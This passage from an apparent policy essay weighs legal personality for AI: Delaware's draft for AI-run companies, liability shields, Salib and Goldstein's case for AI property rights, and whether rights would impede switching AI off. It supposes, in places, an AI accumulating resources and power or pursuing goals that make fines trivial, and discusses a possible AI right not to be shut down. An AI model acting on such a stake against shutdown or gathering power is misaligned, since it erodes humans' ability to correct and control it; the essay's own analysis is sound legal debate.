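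The Delaware draft guards against the first problem during the trial, because a committee must approve each application and one AI company can't own another. A permanent law without that committee would need some other safeguard. The second problem also weakens the proposal by Leibo and colleagues, who focus on individual agents and assume that the law already holds the makers of the underlying models accountable. Zucca's argument suggests this is the assumption most likely to be false.

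Others object to who wrote the Delaware plan. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that it was written by the official who would run the trial and the head of the firm building the framework. Quinn reports that the bill would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law, which makes outside scrutiny harder. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

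Hoel and Aguirre oppose the whole approach. They argue that companies run only by machines would shield people from liability, and that almost any right granted to AI would lead to further rights until humans lost control. They want a human in control of every AI system, compulsory registration, and decisions that a court can read.

Their prediction of a slippery slope is hard to assess, because companies have had some personal rights for centuries without getting the vote, but humans have always run them. The liability objection is more concrete and fairly simple to answer, because legal personality doesn't have to come with limited liability. A legislature could let victims sue an AI company and also make its owner and the model's developer liable for whatever the company can't pay. Owners would like this much less than the Delaware draft, which suggests that the liability shield is a large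 part of the new form's appeal.

### Rights as well as duties

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have some rights for the sake of human safety. As Leibo and colleagues summarise their 2024 argument, an AI without property has nothing to lose, so the threat of a penalty can't influence it. An AI that could own property and make contracts would risk losing them if it broke the rules, as humans and companies do.

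Fines would deter an AI only if it cared about keeping what it has. They deter companies mainly because the people behind them want the money. An AI's goals depend on its training, and an AI that cared about something else might treat a fine as a minor cost. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* also mentions the worry that legal personality could make AI less safe by letting it accumulate resources and power. An AI with more property would have more to lose from a fine, but it could also do more with that property in the meantime.

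Giving an AI a single economic right needn't prevent humans from switching it off. Courts can dissolve companies even though companies own property. Switching an AI off becomes harder to justify legally if it has rights for its own sake. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a car maker can recall a defective model, but a recall of AI systems that were persons with fundamental rights would have to respect those rights. The paper proposes balancing the systems' rights against other people's, as courts already do when rights conflict. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly maintains that humans would keep their right to state protection from harm by AI.

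The device cases support partial status more than any other conclusion about AI, because they show judges classifying the same object differently in different disputes without much trouble. However the court classified a prosthesis, there was usually still a person on each side of the dispute. When a court refused to treat a broken prosthetic leg as part of its wearer, he could still claim for damaged property, and when it agreed, he could receive the compensation himself. But legislators who give an AI partial status can easily leave the victim facing a defendant with no assets.

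That is a reason to begin with duties, as maritime law did with ships, and to keep a human or a solvent company ultimately liable for what the AI does. Rights would need a separate justification. A right to hold money might be useful if it ensured that victims got paid. A right not to be switched off would make sense only if the AI had interests of its own, and no court has had to decide whether any AI does.
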